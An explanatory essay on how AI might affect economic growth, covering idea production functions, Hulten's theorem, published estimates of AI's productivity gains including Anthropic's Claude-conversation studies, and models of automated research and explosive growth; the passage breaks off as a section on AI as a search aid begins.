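# AI, the production of ideas and economic growth: how faster innovation could change the size and make-up of the economy

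## How new ideas raise living standards

Economic growth is the increase in an economy's output over time. When output grows faster than population, the average person has more to live on. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles I. Jones (2026) puts US growth at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years. At that rate, income doubles every 35 years and rises almost twentyfold over the whole period.

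More machines, buildings and schooling account for part of the rise in living standards. Most of the rest shows up as total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital and the usual measure of technology. Artificial intelligence could raise TFP in two ways. It can save people time on work they already do, and it can help them find new ideas, such as better chips, drugs or production methods. The second way creates a feedback loop, because new ideas raise output and a richer economy can pay for more research. How strong that feedback might be depends on how ideas enter production. Paul Romer developed the modern account of this and shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for it.

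### One design, any number of users

Most inputs, such as a surgeon's hour, a lathe or a litre of diesel, are rival, meaning that one person's use of them prevents another's. Growth economists define an idea as a set of instructions for making or doing something. Ideas are nonrival because any number of people can follow the same instructions at once. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and sugar that keeps children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Once someone had worked out the proportions, every parent could use them without limiting anyone else's use.

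Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, uses a disk-drive factory to show how ideas affect production. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive. It then builds a $10 million plant and hires 100 workers to make 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second plant and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If it had also spent twice the engineering time and designed a 30-megabyte drive, it would have doubled all its inputs and produced three times as much storage. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

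For the same reason, income per person depends on the total stock of ideas and not on ideas per head. An employer who wants to equip a million office workers has to buy a million computers, but somebody has to write the spreadsheet program only once. In the simplest model, output is A × L, where A is the stock of ideas and L is the number of people making goods. Divide by the population, and income per person comes to A times the share of people who make goods. The size of the population has dropped out, and A has stayed whole. (Jones also allows an exponent on A, which scales income growth up or down without changing the argument.)

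Increasing returns make it hard to pay for new designs. If the drive maker sold each drive for what one more drive costs to make, its revenue would cover the plant and the workers but leave nothing to pay the engineers. Romer's solution was to give the inventor a patent and let the firm charge more than that cost. The patent stops rivals from making the same product, but other inventors can still read the filing and learn something useful for a different product, so each design also helps later research.

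### The idea production function

Growth economists sum up that last step in an idea production function, a rule that links research input and existing knowledge to new knowledge. In the notation of Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, it amounts to

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the stock of ideas, and dA/dt is the amount that research adds to it per year.
- R is research input, in the basic model simply the number of researchers.
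- λ (lambda) measures duplication. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress at any moment. With λ = 0.5 they make only 1.4 times as much, because some of them chase the same discoveries.
- β (beta) measures how much harder further progress becomes as technology advances.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, g = R^λ / A^β. If β = 1, each time technology doubles, the same research staff produces half the percentage growth as before. If β = 3, it produces an eighth. When β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help researchers add more in absolute terms, though less than in proportion to the level of technology, and when β is above 1, even the absolute additions shrink as technology advances.

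Steady growth needs g to stay constant, so the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. The top, R^λ, grows at λ times the growth rate of research input. The bottom, A^β, grows at β times g. Setting the two equal gives

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of research input

With λ = 1 and β = 3, for example, research input that grows 3% a year supports 1% annual growth in technology. Technology growth moves towards this rate from any starting point. If A is growing faster than 1% a year, A^β grows faster than R^λ, so technology growth slows. If A is growing more slowly, the reverse happens.

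### Romer's case and Jones's case

Romer set β = 0 (and λ = 1). The denominator then disappears, and the growth rate depends on how many people do research. A constant research staff therefore produces constant exponential growth, and a subsidy that moves more people into research raises the growth rate permanently. Economists call such models fully endogenous, because choices inside the economy set its long-run growth rate. Romer wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He made this assumption partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were running out, and he thought evidence should settle the question.

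Jones (1995) presented evidence that β is not 0. If it were, the growing research effort of the industrial countries should have steadily raised their growth rates, and it had not. He proposed a modified Romer model in which β is above 0. Growth still comes from research in this model, but it lasts only as long as research input keeps growing, so the model is called semi-endogenous. The share of people who work as researchers can't exceed 100%, so in the long run research input can grow no faster than the population, even with subsidies.

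The record supports Jones on the basic point, since nearly all estimates of β are above zero. They run from about 0.2 for computer chips to 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans, with about 3 for the US economy as a whole. The record can't establish that β will stay where it has been, as Jones concedes in his 2019 article. He compares research to a diamond mine, where rich veins may alternate with poor ones and the diamonds may run out.

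His version also makes nonrivalry matter more. With β = 0, a fixed number of researchers would make knowledge grow exponentially even if knowledge were rival, like a machine. With β above 0, the number of researchers must grow to keep knowledge growing, and their work raises income per person only because everyone shares the whole stock of knowledge. A large population doesn't by itself make a country rich, because ideas cross borders. Luxembourg, for example, uses inventions from other countries. The relevant population is therefore roughly the combined population of all the countries that do research.

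### Level effects and growth effects

The two cases differ most in how they respond to a one-time increase in research. In one economy, λ = 1 and β = 3, research input grows 3% a year, and technology grows 1%. Its research staff doubles once, then goes back to growing 3% a year. In the other economy, β = 0 and technology also grows 1% a year with a constant research staff, which then doubles once.

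| Years after the doubling | Technology without the doubling | With it, β = 3 | Growth rate, β = 3 | With it, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.6% | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 1.38 | 1.4% | 1.49 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.1% | 2.72 |
| 100 | 2.72 | 3.40 | 1.0% | 7.39 |

In both economies, growth jumps to 2% at once. Where β = 3, it then falls back because faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner. After a century, technology is 25% above the path it would otherwise have followed, and it never gets more than 26% above it. This is a level effect, meaning a one-time rise in output, even if it takes decades to arrive. Where β = 0, growth stays at 2% and the gap keeps widening, which is a growth effect. With β = 3, a growth effect would require research input to grow faster permanently. If it grew 6% a year instead of 3%, for example, technology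 would grow 2% a year.

A level effect can still be very large. In his 2021 paper, Jones calculates how long growth takes to fall from 2% to 1.5%, halfway back to its original 1%. It takes about 14 years with β = 3, 41 years with β = 1 and 203 years with β = 0.2. With β = 0.2, one doubling of research (with λ = 1) would eventually leave technology 32 times as high as it would otherwise have been. For the first century, this would be hard to distinguish from a growth effect.

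Something similar may have happened in the United States. Jones splits the 2% annual growth in income per person since 1950 into its sources:

- about 0.5 percentage points from rising education;
- 0.2 from a larger share of people in work;
- 0.3 from a better match of talent and resources to uses, for instance as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined;
- 0.7 from a rising share of people in research;
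- 0.3 from population growth.

Everything on that list except population growth is a level effect, which can raise growth only temporarily. Time spent in school, for example, can't keep rising forever. On these numbers, long-run growth would fall from 2% to about 0.3% a year. He calls the calculation back-of-the-envelope, and the last two figures in particular depend on an assumed λ/β of one third. Still, growth in US research employment had already slowed from 3.4% a year before 2003 to 2.1% a year in the fifteen years after.

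More people could become researchers, since by Jones's count fewer than 10 million of the world's 7 billion people worked full time in research. If the development of China, India and other countries multiplied that number by seven, incomes would end up about 90% higher, which is again a level effect. But birth rates in many rich countries are already too low to keep the population from shrinking. If the number of researchers shrinks steadily, the stock of ideas in the model approaches a ceiling and living standards stop rising.

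### Tasks, substitutes and shares of income

Researchers so far have been people. To include machines, economists use a task model, in which output requires many tasks, each done by people or machines. In the version in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), firms give each task to whichever does it more cheaply. Automation is the switch from workers to machines, which happens in one task after another as machines improve relative to their cost. Farmers once tilled fields by hand, later used an ox and plough, and now use tractors with satellite guidance.

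How much a better machine adds to total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When the relative price of two inputs changes by 1%, firms change the ratio in which they use them by σ%. Trucks and trains, an example from Romer, are close substitutes, with σ above 1, because a firm with plenty of trucks can do without most of its rail freight. Computers and communications networks are complements, with σ below 1, because extra computers do little for a firm whose network can't carry the data.

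The standard formula for two tasks is

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If machines multiply the output of one task by 100 and leave a second task unchanged, the effect on total output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two. Starting from one unit of each task, total output rises about thirtyfold if σ = 2. If σ = 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and even an infinite amount of the first task would only double it. The second task is then a weak link, an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output.

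The split of spending between the tasks also changes. Each task began with half, but after the hundredfold improvement the first takes 91% if σ = 2 and 1% if σ = 0.5. The better machines become at an essential task, the smaller its share of spending. Jones and Tonetti find this pattern in the share of US business income paid for the use of computers, which rose to 4.3% in the dot-com years and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. One product can't settle the value of σ for the whole economy, but most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are also below 1, and in this model those estimates are an upper limit for σ between tasks.

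The labour share of national income is the total paid to people for the tasks they do. The capital share goes to the owners of machines, buildings and other capital, including computing power. In US private business, the labour share has averaged 65% since 1950 and the capital share 35%. But the labour share has been falling. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports a drop from 66.2% of nonfarm business income in late 1960 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives a lower figure for the next quarter. Most of that decline came before current AI, since the share was already between 54% and 57% in most years after 2010.

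The labour share held up for a surprisingly long time in the 20th century, given how much work machines took over. In Joseph Zeira's early task model, published in 1998, σ is in effect 1, and every newly automated task raises both the capital share and the growth rate. For most of the century neither rose much. One explanation is that tasks are complementary. Automation shifts new tasks to capital, but the falling cost of tasks that machines already do shrinks capital's share of spending, and the two effects can roughly cancel out. Another is that people invented new tasks for workers as fast as machines took over old ones.

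Research also consists of tasks, and machines have long done some of them, from DNA sequencing to numerical simulation. People have remained the scarce input, and their number depends on births, schooling and how many choose research. Computing power isn't limited in this way, because firms buy it out of output, which new ideas increase. If machines did the research, the amount of it would no longer depend on the number of human researchers.

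## The view that AI's effect is the sum of time saved on today's tasks

Most published estimates of AI's effect on growth leave research aside and start from the work people already do. Economists estimate which tasks AI can speed up, how much it saves on each and what share of spending goes to those tasks, and then add up the savings. Researchers can observe wages, hours and the results of workplace experiments, so the method stays close to measured data. When two estimates differ, a reader can trace the difference to a particular input. The method also doesn't require guesses about future inventions.

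### Hulten's theorem

The rule for adding up is Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In a competitive economy without distortions, and for small changes,

TFP growth = the sum, over all activities, of (value of the activity's output ÷ GDP) × (its productivity growth)

For a task that workers do, the weight in the first bracket is the task's share of all wages times the labour share of income. If bookkeeping accounts for 2% of wages and workers receive 60% of income, its weight is 1.2%, and a 10% improvement in bookkeeping raises the economy's TFP by 0.12%.

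The theorem is useful because economists can apply it without a detailed model of how activities fit together. In a competitive market, what firms pay for an activity reflects what a little more of it is worth to them. When bookkeeping gets slightly cheaper, firms may move people and money to other work. But both were already earning about as much as they could anywhere, so moving them adds almost nothing to the gain beyond the saving on the original bookkeeping bill.

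### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied the theorem to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). His calculation has four inputs, and Aghion and Bunel discuss each in *AI and Growth* (2024).

Acemoglu starts with the tasks that large language models could make much faster, which account for 19.9% of GDP. AI won't pay for itself in all of them. Researchers who studied computer vision estimated that, at current costs, US firms would profit from using it in only 23% of the tasks it could do, and he applies that figure to AI in general. This leaves 0.199 × 0.23, or 4.6% of GDP.

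He estimates the saving on each task by averaging the results of two experiments. AI raised the productivity of customer service staff by 14% in one and of professionals doing writing tasks by 40% in the other, an average of 27%. That saving applies only to labour, which is 57% of the cost, so the total cost of an affected task falls by 0.27 × 0.57, or about 15%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a TFP gain of 0.7% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thinks the true figure is probably lower, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, and he expects AI to save less on harder tasks.

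### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel keep the formula, change three of the four inputs and get almost ten times as much.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Range they consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could affect | 0.199 | 0.60 | 0.185–0.68 |
| Share of those tasks where AI pays | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.23–0.80 |
| Labour saving per task | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.27–0.40 |
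| Labour share of cost | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| **TFP gain, points a year** | **0.07** | **0.68** | **0.07–1.24** |

Raising the share of tasks where AI is profitable is the easiest change to defend. By using 23%, Acemoglu in effect assumes that AI gets no cheaper for a decade. If computing costs keep falling at their recent pace of 22% a year, AI would be profitable in about half of the tasks within ten years, and this change alone would double the estimate.

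Aghion and Bunel's larger estimate of the labour saving matters less. They add an experiment in which programmers gained 56%, which Acemoglu left out because the programming task was so narrow. For customer service, they use the gain of about 25% after several months instead of the first month's 14%.

The share of affected tasks has the largest effect, tripling the result, but it is also the least reliable number. It comes from a study that rates jobs by the human abilities they require, whereas Acemoglu's figure is based on ratings of individual tasks. A model can share an ability such as reading comprehension without saving 40% of the time on every task that requires it.

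Aghion and Bunel check their estimate against earlier technologies. Annual growth in labour productivity, meaning output per hour worked, rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when factories electrified in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the digital boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. A gain of around one point a year would therefore have precedents, though neither episode is evidence about AI itself.

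### Adoption and the mix of industries

AI saves nothing on a task until firms use it for that task. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, therefore added adoption rates and an industry breakdown in *Miracle or Myth?*. They estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth, and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. They counted the benefit that other industries get from cheaper inputs, and subtracted some of the gain if spending shifts towards industries that AI improves little. At the time, official statistics and company surveys showed that only 5–15% of firms had adopted AI.

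*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) compares AI's effect on productivity across countries. It assumes a 30% saving on each affected task, the average of the three most precise experimental results. AI affects 50–80% of tasks in industries such as finance, software and professional services, but only 10–30% in farming, mining and construction. Adoption is assumed to follow the paths of older technologies, with electricity as the slow case, computers and the internet as the medium case and mobile phones as the fast one. On these paths, between 30% and about 60% of US firms would use AI in their core work by 2034. Annual labour productivity growth would be 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points higher in the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 points higher in Italy and Japan, which have more manufacturing and slower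 adoption.

Estimates from 2026 are similar. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) analysed 65 US industries in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* and estimated that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points to annual TFP growth. The OECD paper *AI meets trade* (2026) includes international trade. In its central scenario, AI raises annual growth in real income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points across OECD and G20 countries. Countries that adopt AI late still gain in that model, because they can import cheaper goods and services from countries that use it heavily.

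### Anthropic's estimate from real conversations

All of these estimates take their time savings from a handful of experiments. Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, instead used Anthropic's records of 100,000 conversations with its AI model, Claude. They had Claude estimate how long the task in each conversation would have taken a competent professional without AI, and how long the user spent on it with AI. By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cut that by about 80%.

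Tamkin and McCrory then matched the conversations to O*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation. They also used Claude to estimate how workers divide their time among those tasks. Finally, they applied Hulten's theorem, weighting each task by working time and each occupation by its share of US wages. They assumed no gain for tasks that were not in the sample.

If AI adoption became universal over ten years and the models did not improve, annual TFP growth would rise by 1.08 percentage points. Annual labour productivity growth would rise by 1.8 points (the TFP gain divided by the labour share, here 0.6), because higher TFP makes more investment worthwhile. US labour productivity has grown by 1.8% a year since 2019, so its growth rate would double. Tamkin and McCrory call this an exercise based on current usage, not a prediction.

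The TFP figure is about fifteen times Acemoglu's, and most of the difference comes from the saving per task. Each saving enters the calculation as a logarithm, so an 80% saving, which makes a task five times as fast, counts as ln 5, or 1.6, compared with Acemoglu's 0.27. If every task in the sample had this 80% saving, those tasks would need to make up only about 11% of US wages to produce the 1.8 points. Acemoglu's corresponding share is 4.6%.

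Much therefore depends on the 80% figure. Tamkin and McCrory checked Claude's time estimates against 1,000 software tickets, which record programming jobs, the developers' own forecasts and the time each job took. On a measure of how well the estimates ranked the jobs by length, where 1 is a perfect match, Claude scored 0.44 and the developers 0.50. This is a respectable result, because Claude saw only each job's title and description, while the developers knew the code. The gap was wider, at 0.46 against 0.67, on a measure that also reflects how much the times differ. Claude's estimates were too high for short jobs and too low for long ones.

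But the tickets test only the estimates of how long tasks take without AI, and only in software. The 80% also depends on how long people spend with AI, which wasn't checked in a comparable way. Claude has no record of the time a user later spends correcting its draft. Controlled trials have mostly found smaller savings, of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases AI slowed people down. Some of those trials used older models, which may explain part of the gap. If the true saving on the same tasks were 40%, the estimate of 1.8 points would fall below 0.6.

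### Counting failures

In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) repeated the exercise with a million conversations from its Claude.ai app and a million records from its API, through which businesses build Claude into their own software. This time it also had Claude judge whether it had succeeded at each task, and multiplied each time saving by the success rate. The estimated gain in labour productivity growth fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 with the app data and 1.0 with the API data. This method still overstates the gain in one respect, because it counts a failed attempt as no gain when it can waste the user's time.

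Before that adjustment, the larger sample again produced 1.8 points, but this isn't independent support for the earlier figure. Anthropic counted the time saved on a task only if the task appeared at least 200 times, and it chose that cutoff because it reproduced the old result. When it counted every task with at least 15 appearances, the same method gave about 5 points a year. The calculation assumes that AI speeds up every task above the cutoff throughout the US economy. Fifteen conversations in a million are weak evidence for that, and even 200 are not conclusive.

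### Why the theorem works only for small changes

Hulten's theorem uses the weights that tasks have before anything changes, but a large improvement changes those weights. A home inspector might spend five hours on site visits and five hours writing reports. If AI makes the reports 5% faster, the inspector's productivity gain is just under 2.5% by both the theorem and a plain count of hours.

If AI makes report writing five times as fast, the reports take one hour, the visits still take five, and the inspector finishes in six hours instead of ten. Productivity rises by 67%. Weighting the logarithms as Anthropic does gives half of ln 5, or a gain of 124%. The figures differ because Anthropic's calculation treats report writing as half of the job throughout, although by the end it takes only a sixth of the inspector's time and another fivefold speed-up would save just 48 minutes.

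The fixed weights stay correct for large changes only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is exactly 1. If it is lower, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up limit the total gain. When Anthropic sets σ to 0.5 within each occupation, its formula gives the inspector the same 67% as the count of hours, and the estimate for the whole economy falls from 1.8 points to between 0.7 and 0.9. Counting failures brings it to 0.8 with the app data and 0.6 with the API data. With σ = 1.5, where workers can concentrate on whatever AI does best, the estimate rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points before counting failures.

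For the models of late 2025, the figures of 0.6 to 0.8 are easier to defend than the original 1.8, because most jobs can't be done without their slow parts. They also fall inside the range that the OECD economists estimated for the United States from different data. But they still come from adding up occupations with fixed weights, which leaves out any bottleneck between occupations or industries.

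### What the method holds fixed

Tamkin and McCrory assume that AI will be no more capable in ten years than when they took their sample, but a more capable model came out within weeks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, rates each model by the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. That length was about 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in Anthropic's January data, and about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out just after the data ended. The same objection applies to the OECD estimates, which are based on the tasks that the language models of 2023 could affect, in some scenarios with extra software built on top of the models.

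This view also assumes that firms stay organised as they are. When factories first bought electric motors, they kept the layout of the water mill, with every machine lined up along one central shaft. As Aghion and Bunel recount, the large gains came about thirty years after the invention, when each machine had its own small motor and managers could arrange the floor around the flow of work. Measuring the coal saved in the old layout would have missed most of those gains.

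These estimates cover only today's tasks and products. Work that nobody does now, perhaps because it would cost too much, earns no wages, so it has zero weight however cheap AI makes it. Products that don't exist yet have no weight for the same reason. Most of the estimates also keep industry shares at their present level, although the OECD models let them change.

Most of these omissions make the ten-year estimates too low. But assuming universal adoption within a decade is optimistic, and Aghion and Bunel warn that weak competition among suppliers of data and computing power could hold back growth.

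The method also necessarily produces a level effect. Aghion and Bunel note that the extra growth stops once every firm uses AI on every task where it is profitable. They add that their estimate of 0.68 points may be a lower bound, because they count AI's help in producing goods and services but not ideas. Tamkin and McCrory likewise say their model doesn't capture accelerated or automated science, or its effects on productivity, growth and the structure of work.

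This omission follows from the theorem's assumption that the price of an activity reflects its full value. Research is a clear exception, because many people can learn from an invention without paying the inventor. These estimates value an hour that AI saves a chemist at an hour of her pay. If she uses that hour to find a better battery, they don't include the battery's value.

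## The case that AI changes the production of ideas itself

Acemoglu deliberately left science out of his estimate because, according to Agrawal, McHale and Oettl's *AI in Science* (2026), he thought AI unlikely to change the process of science on a large scale within ten years. Charles Jones has used a growth rate of 10% a year in a thought experiment in which computers take over innovation. Much of the difference between the two economists comes from how they treat research, even though research is a small part of the economy.

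### What doubling research productivity is worth

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) uses 3% as a rough figure for research and development's share of the US economy. (Benjamin Jones is an economist at Northwestern University, not the Charles Jones of the earlier sections.) Suppose AI doubles the productivity of all research, so that the same people and equipment produce twice as many new ideas a year. Hulten's theorem gives a TFP gain of 0.03 × ln 2, or about 2%. That is a reasonable estimate of the saving, since the economy could either keep its old pace of research on half the budget, freeing 1.5% of GDP, or keep the budget and get extra research that used to cost 3% of GDP.

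In the semi-endogenous model, by contrast, doubling research productivity raises growth only temporarily. With λ = 1, it has the same effect on the level of technology as a one-time doubling of research staff, and technology ends up 2^(1/β) times as high as it would have been. With β = 3.1, an estimate based on how fast US research effort and productivity have grown, TFP ends up 25% higher.

The gain arrives slowly. If technology was growing at 1% a year beforehand, the gain passes Hulten's 2% during the third year but takes almost seventy years to reach nine tenths of the eventual 25%.

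Part of the gap between 2% and 25% therefore exists because the gains take time to arrive. An investor who discounts future income at a rate four percentage points above the economy's growth rate would value the whole stream of gains as much as an immediate, permanent TFP gain of about 12%. The rest of the gap is the value that inventors can't charge for, which the model includes but the 3% figure doesn't.

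The 25% estimate is generous in assuming that all technological progress comes from research. If some comes from learning on the job or from management improvements that firms don't count as research, doubling research productivity would have a smaller effect. But the effect would have to be less than a tenth as large for Hulten's figure to be a good guide to the long run.

### Automation in the production of goods

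The standard account of how AI might change research comes from Aghion, Jones and Jones's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, circulated in 2017 and published in 2019. They treat AI as the latest stage of automation that has gone on for at least 200 years. The chapter starts with goods and services, then applies the same model to research.

In this version of the task model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. When machines take over another task, the same workforce is spread over fewer tasks, so each gets more workers. These tasks limit output, so automation has the same effect as making every worker more productive. If σ = 0.5 and machines are plentiful, halving the set of tasks left to people quadruples output.

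If firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks every year and σ = 0.5, output eventually grows at a steady 2% a year, even if the population is constant and nothing else improves. The share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero, but in a simulation of this kind by Aghion and colleagues, people still earn about two thirds of national income because the output of machines keeps getting cheaper. Another of their simulations adds 2% annual technical progress and sets the speed of automation to keep the capital share constant. Growth then rises throughout the 150 years that automation continues. Growth can therefore be either steady or rising as automation nears completion, depending on how fast tasks are automated and what else improves.

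Full automation changes the result. With no task left for people, output is simply A × K, where K is the stock of machines and other capital, and machines can build more machines without waiting for workers. The growth rate becomes

growth of output = growth of A + (saving rate × A) − depreciation

If people save 25% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and annual output per unit of capital (A) starts at 0.4 and grows 1% a year, output grows 6% a year at first. After 70 years, A has doubled and output grows 16% a year. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, which is explosive growth in the usual sense, output becomes infinite at a finite date. In their examples, Type II explosions come from research.

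### Automation in research

If machines take over some research tasks and automation then stops, the effect again depends on σ. When σ is below 1, the tasks left to human researchers limit how much the automated tasks can add. As long as β is above 0, a single step of automation has a level effect and does not permanently raise the growth rate.

Continuing automation of research raises the growth rate of technology. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so effective research input grows. At the pace in the goods example, this adds 2 percentage points to the annual growth of research input. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, it adds about 0.65 percentage points to annual technology growth for as long as automation continues at that pace.

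If machines do every research task, the idea production function becomes dA/dt = K × A^(1−β). If people still make all goods, output is A × L. Capital (K) grows with output, and therefore with technology (A), so the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(1−β). When β is below 1, each advance in technology raises the growth rate, and technology becomes infinite in finite time. In a simplified version with no separate capital stock, this takes 100 years if β is 0.5 and growth starts at 2% a year. When β is above 1, growth slows as technology advances.

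Aghion and colleagues assume a β below 1 in their examples of explosion, then raise the evidence against that assumption. Ideas may get harder to find because each new researcher has more to learn before reaching the frontier. AI could ease that problem because a model can absorb far more of the literature than a person can. But ideas may also get harder to find because researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Aghion and colleagues compare this to a fished-out pond, where AI can replace the fishermen but can't add fish. Estimates of β from human research reflect both causes, so the right value for machines may be lower, by an unknown amount.

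They also doubt that very intelligent machines would be enough. Computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while the laws of thermodynamics leave power plants little room to improve. If physical tasks like power generation are essential, AI could become extraordinarily good at thinking but add only modestly to output, unless it also speeds up progress in those tasks.

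### A formula for partly automated research

Between no automation and full automation there is a case that ordinary algebra can solve. Set σ = 1, both in goods production and in research. If machines do a fraction f of research tasks, then with λ = 1

- output: Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)
- research input: R = K^f × L^(1−f)

Here A is TFP, 1−α is the labour share, and the numbers of workers and researchers both grow at the population growth rate, n. Steady growth follows in three steps.

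1. With a constant saving rate, capital grows as fast as output. From the first equation, both then grow at n + g/(1−α), where g is TFP growth. With a labour share of 0.6, a 1% rise in TFP eventually brings 1.67% more output and 1.67% more capital.
2. Research input grows at f times the growth of capital plus (1−f) times n, which comes to n + f × g/(1−α).
3. Steady growth requires research input to grow at β × g. Setting the two equal and solving for g gives

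TFP growth = n / (β − f/(1−α))

With β = 3.1, a labour share of 0.6 and population growth of 1% a year, the formula gives these long-run rates:

| Share of research done by machines (f) | TFP growth per year | Growth of income per person | TFP growth relative to f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32% | 0.54% | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.37% | 0.62% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.44% | 0.74% | 1.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.54% | 0.90% | 1.7 |
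| 1 | 0.70% | 1.16% | 2.2 |

Full automation of research roughly doubles long-run growth. It does no more than that because discoveries get harder as technology improves. After a 1% improvement in TFP, research input must rise by 3.1% to keep up the same growth rate. The improvement also makes the economy richer, which supplies 1.67% more machines and therefore 1.67% more research. This covers a little over half of the required increase, and population growth has to supply the rest.

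The result is fairly sensitive to the labour share. At 53%, close to the latest US figures, full automation multiplies growth by 2.6 instead of 2.2. If the labour share fell below about 32%, the loop would return more than it uses and growth would explode. The general condition for explosive growth is f/(1−α) > β, which machines can meet without doing every task in either goods production or research. Philip Trammell, a Stanford economist, found an error in the last step of the published proof and supplied a correct one. Charles Jones's annotated copy of the chapter links to another correct proof, by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

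Automating research also increases the gain from any other improvement in research. Doubling research productivity raises TFP by 25% in the long run when people do all the research, but by 62% when machines do all of it, because the extra output then funds more research.

Two features of the formula limit its use as a forecast. First, it assumes σ = 1. If research tasks are complements, a constant f below 1 raises the level of technology but not long-run growth, so the middle rows of the table are too optimistic. Second, it makes growth proportional to population growth, so if the population stops growing, the long-run exponential rate is zero with or without machines. Technology would still advance, but ever more slowly. Each doubling of the elapsed time would eventually raise TFP by about 62% with fully automated research and 25% with human research.

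### Production, research or both

Automating research and automating production are separate events, and either could come first. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised September 2025), analyses each separately before combining them.

Automated production is the more dependable source of fast growth. Once machines can do all the work of making goods, including more machines, output grows quickly even if technology stays the same, and faster still if the machines improve. Limited land and minerals would slow this growth but still allow it to be fast. Natural resources account for under 5% of income today. If that share stayed at 5% and machines took over all the work, with a constant population, each 1% of technology growth would support 20% growth in output, compared with about 1.5% now. Even if machines never become cheaper, rising wages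 will eventually make it worth building one that can do all human work, as long as such a machine is possible at some price.

Automating research alone is less certain to transform growth, because people still have to make the goods. That keeps output from running far ahead of technology, which limits the funding for more research. In Trammell and Korinek's basic case, a 1% improvement in technology brings 1% more capital, rather than 1.67%, and β is three times λ. The extra capital therefore offsets only a third of the slowdown that comes from ideas getting harder to find, and long-run growth rises by half, from n/3 to n/2. They also note that some experiments have to follow one another, so growth might approach a ceiling however many machines work in parallel. Useful research may also depend on information that only real economic activity generates, such as how a product fails in customers'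 hands, and that information would grow no faster than the economy.

The long-run growth rate doesn't describe what could happen before the economy reaches it. When AI can replace researchers, firms can move computing power into research much faster than a population can grow. Trammell and Korinek use an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity had doubled about every ten months for six years. The United States spends less than 2% of GDP on information-processing equipment, so research input could multiply many times before a shortage of workers to build chips limited it. In the model, this would be a level effect and would not change the long-run growth rate,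 but it could perhaps be large enough to dominate several decades.

Faster research could also lead to automated production sooner. Trammell and Korinek therefore doubt that the economy would stay for long in the case where machines do only the research, so the modest long-run growth rate in that case is less reassuring. They also leave open whether research by machines would have the same β and λ as research by people. These might differ because a firm can build one larger AI system instead of adding more separate researchers, and it can run many copies of its best model, whereas a growing human research staff has to draw on less able candidates.

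If both research and production are automated, growth explodes for almost any β. In the formula, automating production pushes the labour share towards zero, so f/(1−α) eventually exceeds any threshold, including 3.1. Even if natural resources kept 5% of income, machines would need to do only about 16% of research for growth to explode. The exception is an economy in which resources are essential and their share of income rises as everything else becomes abundant. Growth would then depend on finding better ways to use resources, and if β were above λ, it would eventually slow, but only after a substantial period of acceleration.

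### AI as a search aid

These models all divide research tasks between machines and people. But scientists now often ask AI for candidates and then decide which to pursue. Agrawal and colleagues build their account of science around this kind of help.

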